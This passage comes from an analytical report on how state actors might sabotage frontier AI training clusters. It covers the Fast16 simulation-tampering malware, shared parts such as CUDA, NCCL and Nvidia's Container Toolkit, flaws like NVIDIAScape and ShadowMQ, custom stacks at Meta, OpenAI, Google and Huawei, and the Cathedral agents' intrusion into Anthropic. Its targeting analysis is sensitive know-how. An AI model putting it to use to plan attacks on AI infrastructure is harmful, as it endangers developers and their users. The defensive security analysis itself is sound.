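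The number of groups is firmer evidence than their order. The makers supported at least nine builds, so a single version of a standard program was not enough for them. They could have collected every build on the market and written rules for all of them in advance, so that they didn't need to know which one the target ran. Zero Day describes the result as close to this, malware that would work whichever version a computer had. But if the makers had to add an older build later, they evidently did not start with full coverage. They may have thought the extra work was wasteful, or worried that more rules would raise the risk of crashing something and exposing the operation.

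The file dates suggest that old versions stayed in use for a long time. The copy of LS-DYNA that SentinelLABS matched to the rules dates from October 2003, almost 21 months before the makers built the driver, and they presumably still expected to find it on someone's computer. Engineers who keep a trusted version for years make an attacker's job easier than those who install every update.

### Which programs the makers targeted

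In April, SentinelLABS named three candidate targets for Fast16: LS-DYNA 970, PKPM (a Chinese package for designing buildings) and MOHID (a Portuguese system for modeling water). Symantec confirmed LS-DYNA, added AUTODYN and did not mention the other two. Zero Day reports that, besides LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, there may be a third target that Symantec's researchers could not identify.

The difference comes largely from method. SentinelLABS searched for old files that contained the code patterns in the malware's rules. This can pick out the wrong programs, because unrelated programs can share short stretches of code, especially if they were built with the same compiler, and the driver looked only at programs built with Intel's. Symantec also worked out what the malware's added code did when it ran, and found checks that make sense only for simulations of high explosives.

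The dates also count against PKPM. SentinelLABS found ten matching PKPM files, and the nine with build dates are all from December 2005 or later, after the makers had finished the driver. The makers could not have written their rules from those nine files, though an earlier PKPM build might contain the same code. MOHID is harder to rule out by date because its matching file is from 2002. SentinelLABS said from the start that it could not definitively identify the target, and Symantec acknowledges that some of the patterns may belong to other simulation programs.

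The uncertainty had political consequences. Antiy's *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a response from a Chinese security company, treated all three candidates as confirmed targets. It inferred an American strategy of weakening other countries' buildings and water systems as well as their nuclear work, and warned of failing bridges and dams. Symantec's later findings give that reading little support. Independent analysts also guessed wrong, or at least too broadly. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) examined the tampering code in April, thought LS-DYNA a likely target, and guessed that the makers wanted engineers to overestimate the strength of some material. It acknowledged having no solid evidence about the program and not knowing which physical process the simulations modeled. To identify that process, researchers needed the right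 software to compare with the code and some knowledge of weapons physics.

### Who made it, and whether it worked

No government has admitted to making fast16. The CIA and the NSA told NPR they had nothing to offer, and the Israeli military did not reply. SentinelLABS does not name a maker, but it notes old-fashioned markers in the code that suggest engineers with a background in government or military computing. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. Antiy treats it as American with little hesitation.

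The main evidence that the NSA or an ally made fast16 is the leaked NSA list. Zero Day infers this from the list's odd instruction to ignore the malware, which is a reasonable guess, since operators would hardly be told to ignore an enemy's tool. But the list covered other countries' malware too, so the entry shows only that the NSA knew about fast16. The date on fast16's carrier program is also only about three months before Stuxnet's makers registered servers, so the two projects may have belonged to one campaign against Iran.

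Iran is the most likely victim. Albright points to the timing, the access Fast16's makers needed and the focus on uranium, but does not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. However, American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons program in 2003, two years before Fast16's build dates. Israeli and German agencies believed that Iran restarted it in 2005. Albright thinks research continued on a much smaller scale, without explosive tests, which would have made the engineers more dependent on simulations and so more vulnerable to this kind of sabotage.

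Nobody outside the operation knows whether fast16 delayed a weapon. Albright thinks it could have wasted the engineers' time and lowered their morale, but doubts that any real hardware was based on its false results. Even its use against a target is an inference. Guerrero-Saade argues that it must have been deployed, because otherwise nobody could have found a sample. Zero Day suggests that the Shadow Brokers could instead have uploaded a copy from the stolen NSA files. The entry on the NSA list is better evidence of use, because the list existed to help operators recognize what they might find on other people's computers.

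## The parts that AI clusters have in common

Fast16's makers had two commercial programs to study, but someone who wants to study an AI cluster can get many more of its parts, from the chips up to the training software. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, published in July 2026, describes these parts and names typical products at most layers, but does not cover how widely operators use each one. Market researchers publish figures for hardware because chip companies report their revenue. Figures for software are scarcer because nobody has to report which free software they run.

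### Chips, racks and networks

Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves make up most of the rest. These figures are estimates, because chip companies rarely publish exact sales. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, explains in its *Methodology* how it estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the company's revenue, often with a good deal of uncertainty.

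Nvidia's share varies a lot by country. In China it fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, because American export controls limited supply and local competitors grew. Huawei shipped 572,000 and took 28 percent. These percentages match the numbers of chips shipped, so they don't reflect differences in computing power between chips. Li (2026) reported in July that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

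Outside the United States and China, Nvidia is close to universal. Einstein's *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index* (2026) gives Nvidia a 92 percent share among "sovereign" language models, which countries develop at home to avoid depending on foreign ones. Benzinga's *Nvidia's Next AI Gold Rush Is Here* (2026) adds that Counterpoint looked at more than 80 countries, about 55 of which had such models. But the MAIM proposal is mainly about the United States and China, which the 92 percent leaves out. An American operation against a Chinese project might encounter Huawei chips, and a Chinese operation against Google would encounter Google's own. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of chips it designed itself.

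Nvidia GPUs also come in different models. By January 2026 a recent one, the B300, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the older H100's share had dropped below 10 percent, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Nvidia also sells much of what connects the chips. Its NVLink joins GPUs within a rack, and InfiniBand, a fast networking system built for supercomputers, or high-speed Ethernet joins the racks. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Quietly Claims Top Spot In The Datacenter Ethernet Switching Market*, reported that Nvidia became the largest seller of Ethernet switches for data centers in the first quarter of 2026. A developer can now buy both ready-built GPU racks and the network between them from Nvidia.

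### From firmware to PyTorch

Firmware is software stored in a device that starts the device and controls it at the lowest level. Guo and Tomlinson rank tampering with firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centers, because firmware runs with high privileges and malicious changes to it can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. They pay particular attention to the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on a server's motherboard. Administrators use it to monitor the server remotely, restart it and update its firmware, independently of the operating system. It is the part of a server most like a Siemens controller at Natanz, because it acts on the hardware from below the software that people normally watch.

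The driver lets the operating system use the GPU, and CUDA runs on top of it. AMD and Intel have their own equivalents. CUDA and NCCL run on Nvidia's GPUs, so their use roughly follows the use of those GPUs.

The next layer up consists of containers and job schedulers. A container packages a program with the other software it needs and separates it from other programs on the machine. Nvidia's Container Toolkit lets programs inside containers use the GPUs. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz estimated that a flaw in the Toolkit left about 37 percent of cloud environments open to attack (Çıtak, 2025), so at least that share must have been using the Toolkit. A scheduler decides which job runs on which machines. Guo and Tomlinson name Slurm, which is common in clusters that work like scientific supercomputers, and Kubernetes, which operators increasingly use to manage containers.

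PyTorch is the top layer. For the largest models, developers can add free libraries such as Nvidia's Megatron Core, which is built on PyTorch and helps spread one model over many GPUs.

Guo and Tomlinson point out that an attack on the power and cooling controls could also take a data center out of service. Such an attack would involve little of Nvidia's software, because industrial companies make the controllers, as they did for Natanz.

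| Layer | Standard product | Share of use | Is the code or documentation public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia GPUs | Just over 60% of AI computing power worldwide; 34% of chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 | Programming guides yes, chip designs no |
| Network | NVLink, InfiniBand, Ethernet | Nvidia was the largest seller of data center Ethernet switches in early 2026 | Ethernet and InfiniBand standards yes, NVLink mostly no |
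| Server firmware | Several makers | No reliable figure | Some standards yes, most code no |
| GPU driver | Nvidia's driver | Roughly follows Nvidia's GPUs | Part of the code |
| GPU programming | CUDA | Roughly follows Nvidia's GPUs | Documentation yes, most code no |
| Data exchange between GPUs | NCCL | Roughly follows Nvidia's GPUs | Code and documentation |
| Containers | Nvidia Container Toolkit | At least 37% of cloud environments in July 2025 | Code and documentation |
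| Job schedulers | Slurm, Kubernetes | No reliable figure | Code and documentation |
| Framework | PyTorch | Most AI models | Code and documentation |
| Power and cooling controls | Industrial controllers from several vendors | No reliable figure | Manuals often, site plans rarely |

The middle and top layers are the most open, and an attacker can read their code line by line. Iran's engineers never published anything like this about Natanz, even on television. But the table only lists products and doesn't show how any one cluster is set up. The pressure payload in Stuxnet depended on which valve belonged to which centrifuge. The equivalent facts about an AI cluster would include how many GPUs the operator uses, how it connects them and how it divides a model among them, and no vendor's manual contains those.

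### The monoculture argument

People worried about the dangers of shared software before modern AI. In 2003, *CyberInsecurity*, by Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, criticized the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which then made up 94 percent of consumer operating systems sold in the United States. Two worms, Nimda and Slammer, had recently hit huge numbers of Windows machines. The paper argued that the worms spread so quickly because nearly all computers had the same weaknesses, so the worms' makers had to guess very little about each new one.

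Spare machines protect well against random faults, because a second computer is unlikely to break at the same time as the first, but they do not protect against an attack that works on both. Geer and colleagues concluded that the remedy was variety, as when a farmer grows more than one crop. The industry association that published their report had campaigned against Microsoft for years, but the argument about redundancy does not depend on who published it. Fast16 supports the argument, because engineers who reran a simulation on another computer could get the same wrong answer.

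Guo and Tomlinson write that many defective chips pass factory testing and then return wrong results without reporting an error, and that Google deals with this through software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. Those measures were designed for faults that occur on one chip and not on its neighbor. Code that altered a calculation in the same way on every chip would pass any check that only compared chips with each other.

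Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, later found three problems with its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). First, computers that run the same operating system still differ in their networks, firewalls, patches and settings, which is partly why a worm called Storm infected between 1 and 10 million of the more than a billion computers it might have reached. Second, variety takes money and expertise, and one system that experts have secured may be much safer than two that they have not. Third, a little variety gives little protection. Two operating systems are far short of the hundreds of potato varieties that protected South American farmers from blight, and an intruder can attack whichever of the two is weaker. Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist, made a similar point in a debate that eWeek covered, saying that defenders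 would need to split operating systems "not into two but into millions".

The 2003 report also makes a distinction that matters more for AI than the farming comparison. Geer and colleagues said that an attack threatens a whole society only if it spreads from machine to machine without limit or hits a target that is unique and indispensable. They were worried about attacks that spread. They thought a country could defend unique targets by concentrating people and money on them, and that advanced societies had mostly done so. A leading AI project is much closer to a unique target than to a home computer, so the best-known argument against monocultures wasn't really about such projects. However, Hendrycks and Khoja think most AI companies have not spent enough on security.

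### Langner on standardized plants

Langner's argument is closer to the question because it is about sabotage. He thought in 2013 that Stuxnet had needed a state's resources, above all for intelligence, infiltration and testing, but that similar attacks on ordinary infrastructure would not. He wrote that modern power stations, electrical substations and chemical plants use standard control systems from a handful of vendors per industry, often in similar or identical configurations.

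He concluded that intelligence becomes easy to gather, because an engineer who understands the control system of one power station can use most of that knowledge at another with the same product and version. An attacker can learn which product a plant uses from its job advertisements, and can hire engineers who are tired of low pay and night shifts. He also concluded that attack tools become reusable, because once a skilled person has worked out how to attack a system, others can package the method as software that far less skilled people can use.

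Parts of this carry over to AI. Companies advertise for engineers who know PyTorch, CUDA or Kubernetes, and thousands of people have worked with all three. But AI engineers are among the best-paid workers in the world, so a low salary is unlikely to be what tempts them. The argument also depends heavily on the condition "same product and version", and AI developers replace both often.

Langner wrote that the attackers who gain from standardization are those with many possible targets, because they can accept a crude tool that often fails. Damaging one substation achieves almost nothing, but damaging several at once could bring down a grid. He thought it unreasonable to expect a sophisticated attack on a single high-value American target in peacetime, because an opponent would get more for its money elsewhere. MAIM requires the kind of attack that he thought a sensible opponent would avoid.

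### The Container Toolkit flaws

Researchers at Wiz found two flaws in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that show some of what a shared weakness can do. Each let a program break out of its container and reach the machine underneath, where it might also reach other customers' data and models. In the abstract for their Black Hat talk, *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (2025), they described Nvidia's software as a single point of failure for AI infrastructure.

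Ben-Sasson and Riancho tested the earlier flaw on real cloud services by signing up as ordinary customers. According to a summary of their talk *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), it worked against more than ten providers. They described three in detail, Microsoft's Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate, where the same flaw had very different results. By their own account, they had "minor impact" at one, set off the security team at another and took over the whole service at the third. According to the same summary, they reached no other customer's data on Azure, but could access every customer's models and source code on DigitalOcean's Paperspace service.

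Nvidia fixed the flaw in September 2024 with version 1.16.2 of the Toolkit, and the researchers helped Replicate and DigitalOcean repair their systems (Ben Sasson and Riancho, slides for *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, 2025).

Wiz demonstrated the second flaw, NVIDIAScape, at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025 and won $30,000. The figure of 37 percent of cloud environments refers to this flaw. Nvidia published a bulletin with the fix in mid-July, and CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) passed it on to French universities within days. Before the fix, anyone else who had found the flaw could have exploited it, and nobody can say whether anyone had found it.

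SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that the flaw posed the biggest risk to services that let customers run their own containers on shared machines, such as cloud companies that rent out GPUs by the hour. A developer with its own cluster does not normally let strangers run code on it, so an attacker would first need another way in. The flaw could then help the attacker move between parts of the cluster.

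### ShadowMQ

A monoculture can form even when operators choose different products. In November 2025 Oligo Security described a pattern it called ShadowMQ, a serious flaw it had found over the previous year in several competing inference servers, the programs that run finished AI models and answer users' requests. The servers accepted certain network messages without checking that they were safe, so an attacker could use such a message to run code on the server.

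The flaw began in Meta's software for its Llama models, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Programmers at other projects copied the code, sometimes line for line, and the flaw with it. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* lists six affected projects, including software from Nvidia and Microsoft and two popular open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang. Cyber Security News names xAI, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business among the organizations that use SGLang.

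Meta fixed its own code in 2024, but that did not fix the copies in other projects. Oligo's researchers had to find the same lines in each project and report them to each team. The teams fixed them at different times, some more completely than others. Nvidia can fix its software with one update for everyone who installs it, but copied code has no single owner who could issue such an update.

The case shows a limit of variety as a defense, because a company that ran two different servers so that one flaw could not stop both might still have had the same flaw in each. It is less relevant to sabotage of training, because inference servers mostly run finished models. However, developers also use these servers during training, when a model practices on tasks and learns from its score.

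### One project or many

Both cases gave an intruder access to many systems, but what the intruder could do there depended on the owner. The same was true of Stuxnet, whose spread to computers around the world did not help it break centrifuges and made discovery more likely.

Shared parts can sometimes help with the payload too. Guo and Tomlinson mention research in which an attack on a GPU's memory badly reduced the accuracy of the AI models stored in it. Developers would easily notice such a crude loss of accuracy, though, because they test their models throughout training. Fast16's makers could do subtler damage only because they knew what their victims were calculating.

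Some simple arithmetic shows why scale is worth more to Langner's attacker than to a state with one target. Suppose a tool works on any given system with probability $p$, and the attacker tries it on $n$ systems. The expected number of successes is

$$np.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and 50 power stations, the attacker can expect five successes, which may be enough. A state that wants to stop one particular training run has a 10 percent chance, however many other clusters use the same software. Of the three cloud services that Ben-Sasson and Riancho described, the researchers took over one completely. That would be a good result for a criminal who could use any of the three, but a poor one for a state that needed to get into Azure.

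This is too hard on the attacker in one respect. Stopping a single American company might achieve little if several others are close behind it, so a state might have to sabotage all the leading projects at about the same time. If there are $k$ of them and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of stopping all of them is

$$p^k.$$

If the tool has a 50 percent chance of working on each of four projects, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 6 percent chance of working on all four. If the clusters were identical, the tool would work on all four or on none, and that chance would rise to 50 percent. So shared parts help a state most when it has several rivals to stop, because they make the tool more likely to work on all of them or none. Real clusters fall somewhere between these cases. The varied results at the three cloud providers suggest that the effect of a flaw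 depends a lot on local conditions, even when the flaw is in the same program, though three examples are few.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A state planning sabotage would therefore have few owners to study. Each of them can also afford a large security team, and Geer and colleagues thought unique targets were defensible in that situation.

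Shared parts create another problem for the attacker, whose own side uses them too. A government that finds a flaw in PyTorch or Nvidia's driver and keeps it secret leaves its own laboratories exposed to anyone else who finds it. If victims discover the tool, they can study it and perhaps reuse it, as others could with Stuxnet. The government that built Stuxnet's pressure payload did not face this risk, because nobody else had Iran's exhaust valves. China has more freedom here than it once did, because so many of its chips now come from Huawei, but would still have to worry about the Nvidia clusters that train its best models.

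### What defenders gain

When everyone uses the same software, one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Shared software also attracts outside researchers who look for flaws and report them. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* announced a set of weaknesses in Triton, an Nvidia program that serves AI models to users, and thanked Nvidia for its swift response. Wiz had already reported both Container Toolkit flaws, so its research has led to three rounds of repairs. Contests such as the one in Berlin pay other teams to do the same work. Software that a developer writes for its own use gets no such attention, though it is also harder for outsiders to study.

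Updates sometimes defeat attacks by accident. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025) describes preparing an attack on Ollama, a program for running AI models, for the Berlin contest. Two weeks before the contest, when the attack was almost working, Ollama's developers reorganized a large amount of code and removed the flaw without announcing it. An attacker who relies on a public program can't control how its developers change it.

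But outside scrutiny misses things. Oligo found ShadowMQ in the public code of some of the world's most popular AI projects, after programmers had copied it from one project to another. A government with a large budget can search the same code as the volunteers, and it has no reason to report what it finds. Guo and Tomlinson also say that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack has fallen steeply since 2018, so a published repair can start a race between operators installing it and attackers exploiting the flaw.

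The benefits are weakest in the power and cooling systems. Langner observed that the worst weaknesses in industrial controllers are often features that engineers rely on, such as the ability to overwrite a sensor reading in the controller's memory, so a vendor cannot simply remove them. Siemens at first disputed that its engineering software had any vulnerabilities. About two years after Stuxnet's discovery, it fixed one that the worm had exploited, but others still had no patch when Langner wrote in 2013.

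## The parts that AI developers build for themselves

NCCL and the usual network designs waste computing time on the largest clusters, and the developers who run those clusters have rewritten or replaced them. Some developers also use chips from companies other than Nvidia. Someone who knew only CUDA, NCCL and PyTorch would therefore understand some frontier clusters fairly well and others hardly at all.

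### Google and Anthropic

Google trains its models on its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and programs them mainly with JAX, its alternative to PyTorch. A compiler turns a JAX program into instructions for the whole group of chips, including the steps for exchanging data, so running it on TPUs requires neither CUDA nor NCCL. Outsiders can learn this system because JAX is free to download and Google rents TPUs to cloud customers, but experience with Nvidia's software would help them very little below the level of the model's code.

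The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that Anthropic trains Claude on a mix of Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and will add several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Amazon designs Trainium and supplies the software for it. Amazon is also Anthropic's main training partner, and the two companies work together on Project Rainier, a cluster with hundreds of thousands of AI chips spread over several American data centers.

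An attacker who wanted to interfere with the next Claude model would first have to find out which chips Anthropic was training it on. If one kind of chip became unusable, Anthropic could probably move some of the work to another. But Anthropic has three sets of software to secure, and it depends on engineers at Amazon and Google who know a lot about its clusters.

### Meta's replacement for NCCL

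Meta trained Llama 4, its 2025 family of language models, with standard Nvidia GPUs and PyTorch, but its engineers replaced much of the software between them. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement, NCCLX, and why Meta built it.

When NCCL sends data to a GPU in another machine, it normally copies the data into a holding area on the sending GPU first. The network card then sends it to a matching area on the receiving GPU, which copies it to where the program needs it. The copying uses processing power that could otherwise go to the model. NCCL also splits the data into small pieces so that copying and sending can overlap.

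The small pieces become a problem over long distances. Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs fills several buildings. Compared with a message inside one rack, a message between racks in the same zone takes 7 times as long, one between zones 15 times and one between buildings 30 times. To keep a link busy, the sender must always have

$$D = B \times T$$

of data on its way, where $B$ is the link's bandwidth and $T$ is the time a message takes to arrive and be acknowledged. If $T$ is 30 times longer, $D$ has to be 30 times larger, and NCCL's small pieces leave the link partly idle.

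Meta's engineers solved this with a new transport layer called CTran, in which a thread on the machine's ordinary processor directs the exchange and the network card moves the data straight to its destination. The network card has to know in advance where the data sits in the GPU's memory, but PyTorch often moves data around. Registering a block of memory with the card normally takes up to a few milliseconds and occasionally as long as 100. The engineers therefore extended PyTorch's memory manager so that it could remember blocks it had already registered or set aside a pool of registered blocks.

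Then the direct transfers pushed too much data into the network at once, which NCCL had happened to prevent by sending data in small pieces. So the engineers limited how much data could be in transit on each connection, with separate limits for connections within a rack, between racks, between zones and between buildings.

They also changed what happens when a machine fails, which is common with 100,000 GPUs. In their design, groups of about 4,000 GPUs each train a full copy of the model and average their gradients at the end of every step. If a machine breaks, its group drops out and the others continue. With $S$ as the set of groups still running and $g_j$ as the gradient from group $j$, the update becomes

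$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} g_j,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of groups in the set. The repaired group joins again later.

Si and colleagues report that NCCLX cut the time for each Llama 4 training step by up to 12 percent and made start-up as much as 11 times faster on 96,000 GPUs.

An outsider who knew only the standard software would be right about the chips, CUDA and how a PyTorch program requests an exchange of data, but probably wrong about the code that carries out the exchange. NCCLX still contains ordinary NCCL, and Meta's settings determine whether NCCL or CTran handles each type of exchange. A flaw in NCCL's transport code might therefore affect most of the traffic in one training run and hardly any in the next. The outsider would also wrongly expect one dead machine to stop the run, and would misjudge how long each step should take, which matters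 to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, as Stuxnet's makers did.

Meta has moved further from Nvidia with MTIA 300, a chip it designed mainly to train the models that rank and recommend content. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes et al., 2026) describes the library that replaces NCCL on this chip. NCCL runs exchanges partly on the GPU's computing cores. HCCL prepares a complete plan of each exchange and passes it to separate engines on the chip, which send the data and add up the numbers, so the computing cores are free for the model. Developers still program the chip through PyTorch. The ranking and recommendation models train on hundreds of chips at a time, far fewer than Llama 4, so the chip matters less to a race for superintelligence than NCCLX does.

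### OpenAI's network

OpenAI's best-documented change is to the network that connects the GPUs. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains MRC, a protocol the company developed over two years with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia.

In a conventional AI network, all the data in one transfer follows a single path so that it arrives in order. Two transfers may end up on the same link and slow each other down, and one late transfer can leave many GPUs idle. Software on the switches works out the routes and recalculates them when something breaks. Recalculating can take seconds or tens of seconds, and a single failure has often crashed the whole training job.

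OpenAI first changed the wiring. Each GPU's network connection runs at 800 gigabits per second, and OpenAI split it into smaller links, for example eight links of 100 gigabits to eight different switches. This creates eight parallel networks. A switch that could serve 64 fast links can serve 512 slow ones, and that greatly increases the number of GPUs that a simple network can reach. In a network with two layers of switches that have $k$ ports each, a lower switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for the upper layer, and each upper switch can connect to $k$ lower ones. The most GPUs such a network can connect is therefore

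$$k \times \frac{k}{2} = \frac{k^2}{2}.$$

With 64 ports the total is 2,048 GPUs, and with 512 ports it is 131,072, which matches OpenAI's figure of about 131,000. A conventional network of that size would need three or four layers.

MRC then spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths. Every packet carries the memory address where it belongs, so packets can arrive in any order. When a packet goes missing, MRC stops using its path and sends test packets to check whether the path has recovered. This made the switches' route calculations largely unnecessary, and OpenAI turned them off. The sender now writes the full route into each packet, and the switches follow a fixed table.

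OpenAI uses MRC in all its largest clusters of Nvidia's GB200 systems, including the one in Abilene, Texas. Several links between switches have failed briefly every minute during training without a measurable effect on the job. During one recent training run, OpenAI's staff restarted four switches without coordinating with the people running the job.

Someone who learned about AI networks from standard equipment would expect data to take one path between two GPUs, the switches to choose that path, and a broken link near a GPU to end the run. All three expectations would be wrong in Abilene, where losing one of a GPU's eight links cuts its maximum network speed by an eighth. Accidental crashes are also rarer there, so an unexplained crash would stand out more. But MRC operates below CUDA and PyTorch, so knowledge of those layers would be as useful in Abilene as anywhere else.

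### Other teams that rebuilt the same layer

Chinese developers have changed many of the same things. Si and colleagues credit DeepSeek with showing that NVSHMEM, a different Nvidia library, works well for one of the most frequent data exchanges in models that send each piece of text to a few specialized parts. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built Flux, which exchanges data during the calculations that need it. According to Si and colleagues, Flux works only inside a single machine and requires changes to the program that multiplies matrices, the main calculation in an AI model. An outsider could therefore be wrong to assume that ByteDance uses Nvidia's own version of that program.

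The cluster operator Infrawaves developed a library called VCCL with the AI developer Zhipu AI, Tsinghua University and others. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) lists three complaints about NCCL: its copying competes with the model for the GPU, a failed link forces a restart that wastes computing time, and short disturbances are hard to detect. The first two resemble Meta's reasons. VCCL raised training throughput by up to 5.28 percent and ran in production for several months.

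Separate teams keep replacing the same layer, so an outsider can guess that a large Nvidia cluster will have custom software for moving data between GPUs. Scheduling is harder to predict. Meta's job scheduler, for example, places parts of a model that exchange a lot of data on machines close to each other, and users can set limits on how a job is spread over racks and buildings. Nobody outside the company could work out where a job runs from the software alone.

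| Developer | Custom or non-Nvidia parts | Nvidia or PyTorch parts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU chips, JAX | Few in its own training |
| Anthropic | TPUs and Trainium chips for part of its work | Nvidia GPUs for another part |
| Meta | NCCLX, job scheduler, MTIA chips for recommendations | Nvidia GPUs, CUDA, PyTorch |
| OpenAI | MRC network | Nvidia GPUs |
| ByteDance | Flux | Nvidia GPUs, CUDA |
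| Ascend users in China | Ascend chips, CANN | PyTorch |

### Ascend, CANN and state-backed projects

The last row is the most relevant to a Chinese state project. Huawei's Ascend AI chips come with software called CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, lists CANN's components: the software that launches programs on the chip, a library of ready-made calculations, a compiler, and Huawei's counterpart to NCCL, which is called HCCL but is unrelated to Meta's library of the same name. An add-on called torch_npu translates PyTorch's operations into CANN's, so engineers can keep writing PyTorch without relying on anything from Nvidia.

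Some teams already use Ascend for advanced models. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on an Ascend SuperPOD, a large Huawei system.

A state-backed project in China has good reasons to switch away from Nvidia chips. The United States can restrict their supply, and a project that doesn't use them isn't exposed to flaws in Nvidia's driver or Container Toolkit. An American agency that had prepared tools for Nvidia clusters would need new ones for every layer below PyTorch.

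Every Ascend cluster depends on Huawei's CANN software. Huawei makes the chip and nearly all the software between it and PyTorch, so one flaw could affect every project that switched to Ascend, including those the Chinese state cares about most. Nvidia's position is similar, but its software gets a lot of outside scrutiny. CANN has fewer users, and probably fewer people outside Huawei look for its flaws.

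There is little direct evidence on this. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026), on using AI to write low-level programs for Ascend, treats the task as "data-scarce", meaning that a model has few existing examples to learn from. This is an indirect sign that few people know the chip well, which is probably the case. According to the field study, the Ascend version of vLLM, one of the inference servers with the ShadowMQ flaw, is a separate project that rewrites or overrides large parts of the original. A repair to the original may not reach the rewritten code, so the Ascend version needs its own reviewers.

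Switching to Ascend also removes a risk for the attacker. An American agency could keep a flaw in CANN secret without leaving American laboratories vulnerable, because American developers don't use CANN.

A project that moves to Ascend is therefore safer from criminals and small groups, who are unlikely to spend months learning a system with few targets outside China. A large intelligence agency could put in that time, and could then use what it learned against every Ascend cluster. In the United States, a state-backed project would most likely take over the chips and software of whichever company ran it, so its exposure to sabotage would depend a lot on the company.

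### What developers give away

Developers have published much of this custom work, whereas Iran hid its controller models even from inspectors. Meta released the code of NCCLX, and the team behind VCCL released theirs. OpenAI published the MRC specification through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. It had a practical reason to, since MRC only works if other companies build it into their network cards and switches. Academic researchers publish their configurations so that others can repeat their experiments. *From Experience to Expertise* gives the Ascend model, the operating system and the exact version numbers of the driver, CANN and torch_npu.

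Employees who leave also take knowledge with them. Of the 66 people credited in Bland and colleagues' paper on Meta's chip, 15 did the work "while employed at Meta Platforms", which suggests that nearly a quarter had left by the time it appeared. They are presumably still bound by confidentiality, but they know how the system works, and some may now work for competitors. Staff at OpenAI's five partners on MRC and at Oracle, which built the Abilene site, also know OpenAI's network.

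Anthropic had two leaks in the spring of 2026 involving Mythos, a model it restricted because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) learned of the model from details that a security lapse had left in a publicly accessible database. Unauthorized users later gained access to the model itself, and Tom's Hardware reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors was involved. Both incidents concerned a finished model, which Anthropic has to connect to the outside world for people to use it. A training cluster has fewer outside users and is easier to close off.

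Published papers and code also give an attacker limited information. Si and colleagues give most of their timings as ratios, so a reader learns that messages between buildings take 30 times as long as those within a rack, but not how long either takes. The NCCLX code shows that an exchange can go through NCCL or CTran, but which one Meta uses in a given training run, and how high its engineers set the caps on data, depend on settings that may differ from job to job. These details are closer to the valve plan at Natanz than to the Siemens manuals. An attacker would need them for a precise payload and would probably have to get them from inside the company.

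### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems. Four former staff members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier, and it said its AI agents took under 12 hours to get in. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages on the workplace chat service Slack, including some about Anthropic's advanced models.

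Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It said that Cathedral never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic also objected to Cathedral's account. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to the business software. If so, the 12 hours don't include the failed attempt. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Chowdhary describes the test as part of Anthropic's authorized program for outside researchers,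 but eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and minimized its access to data.

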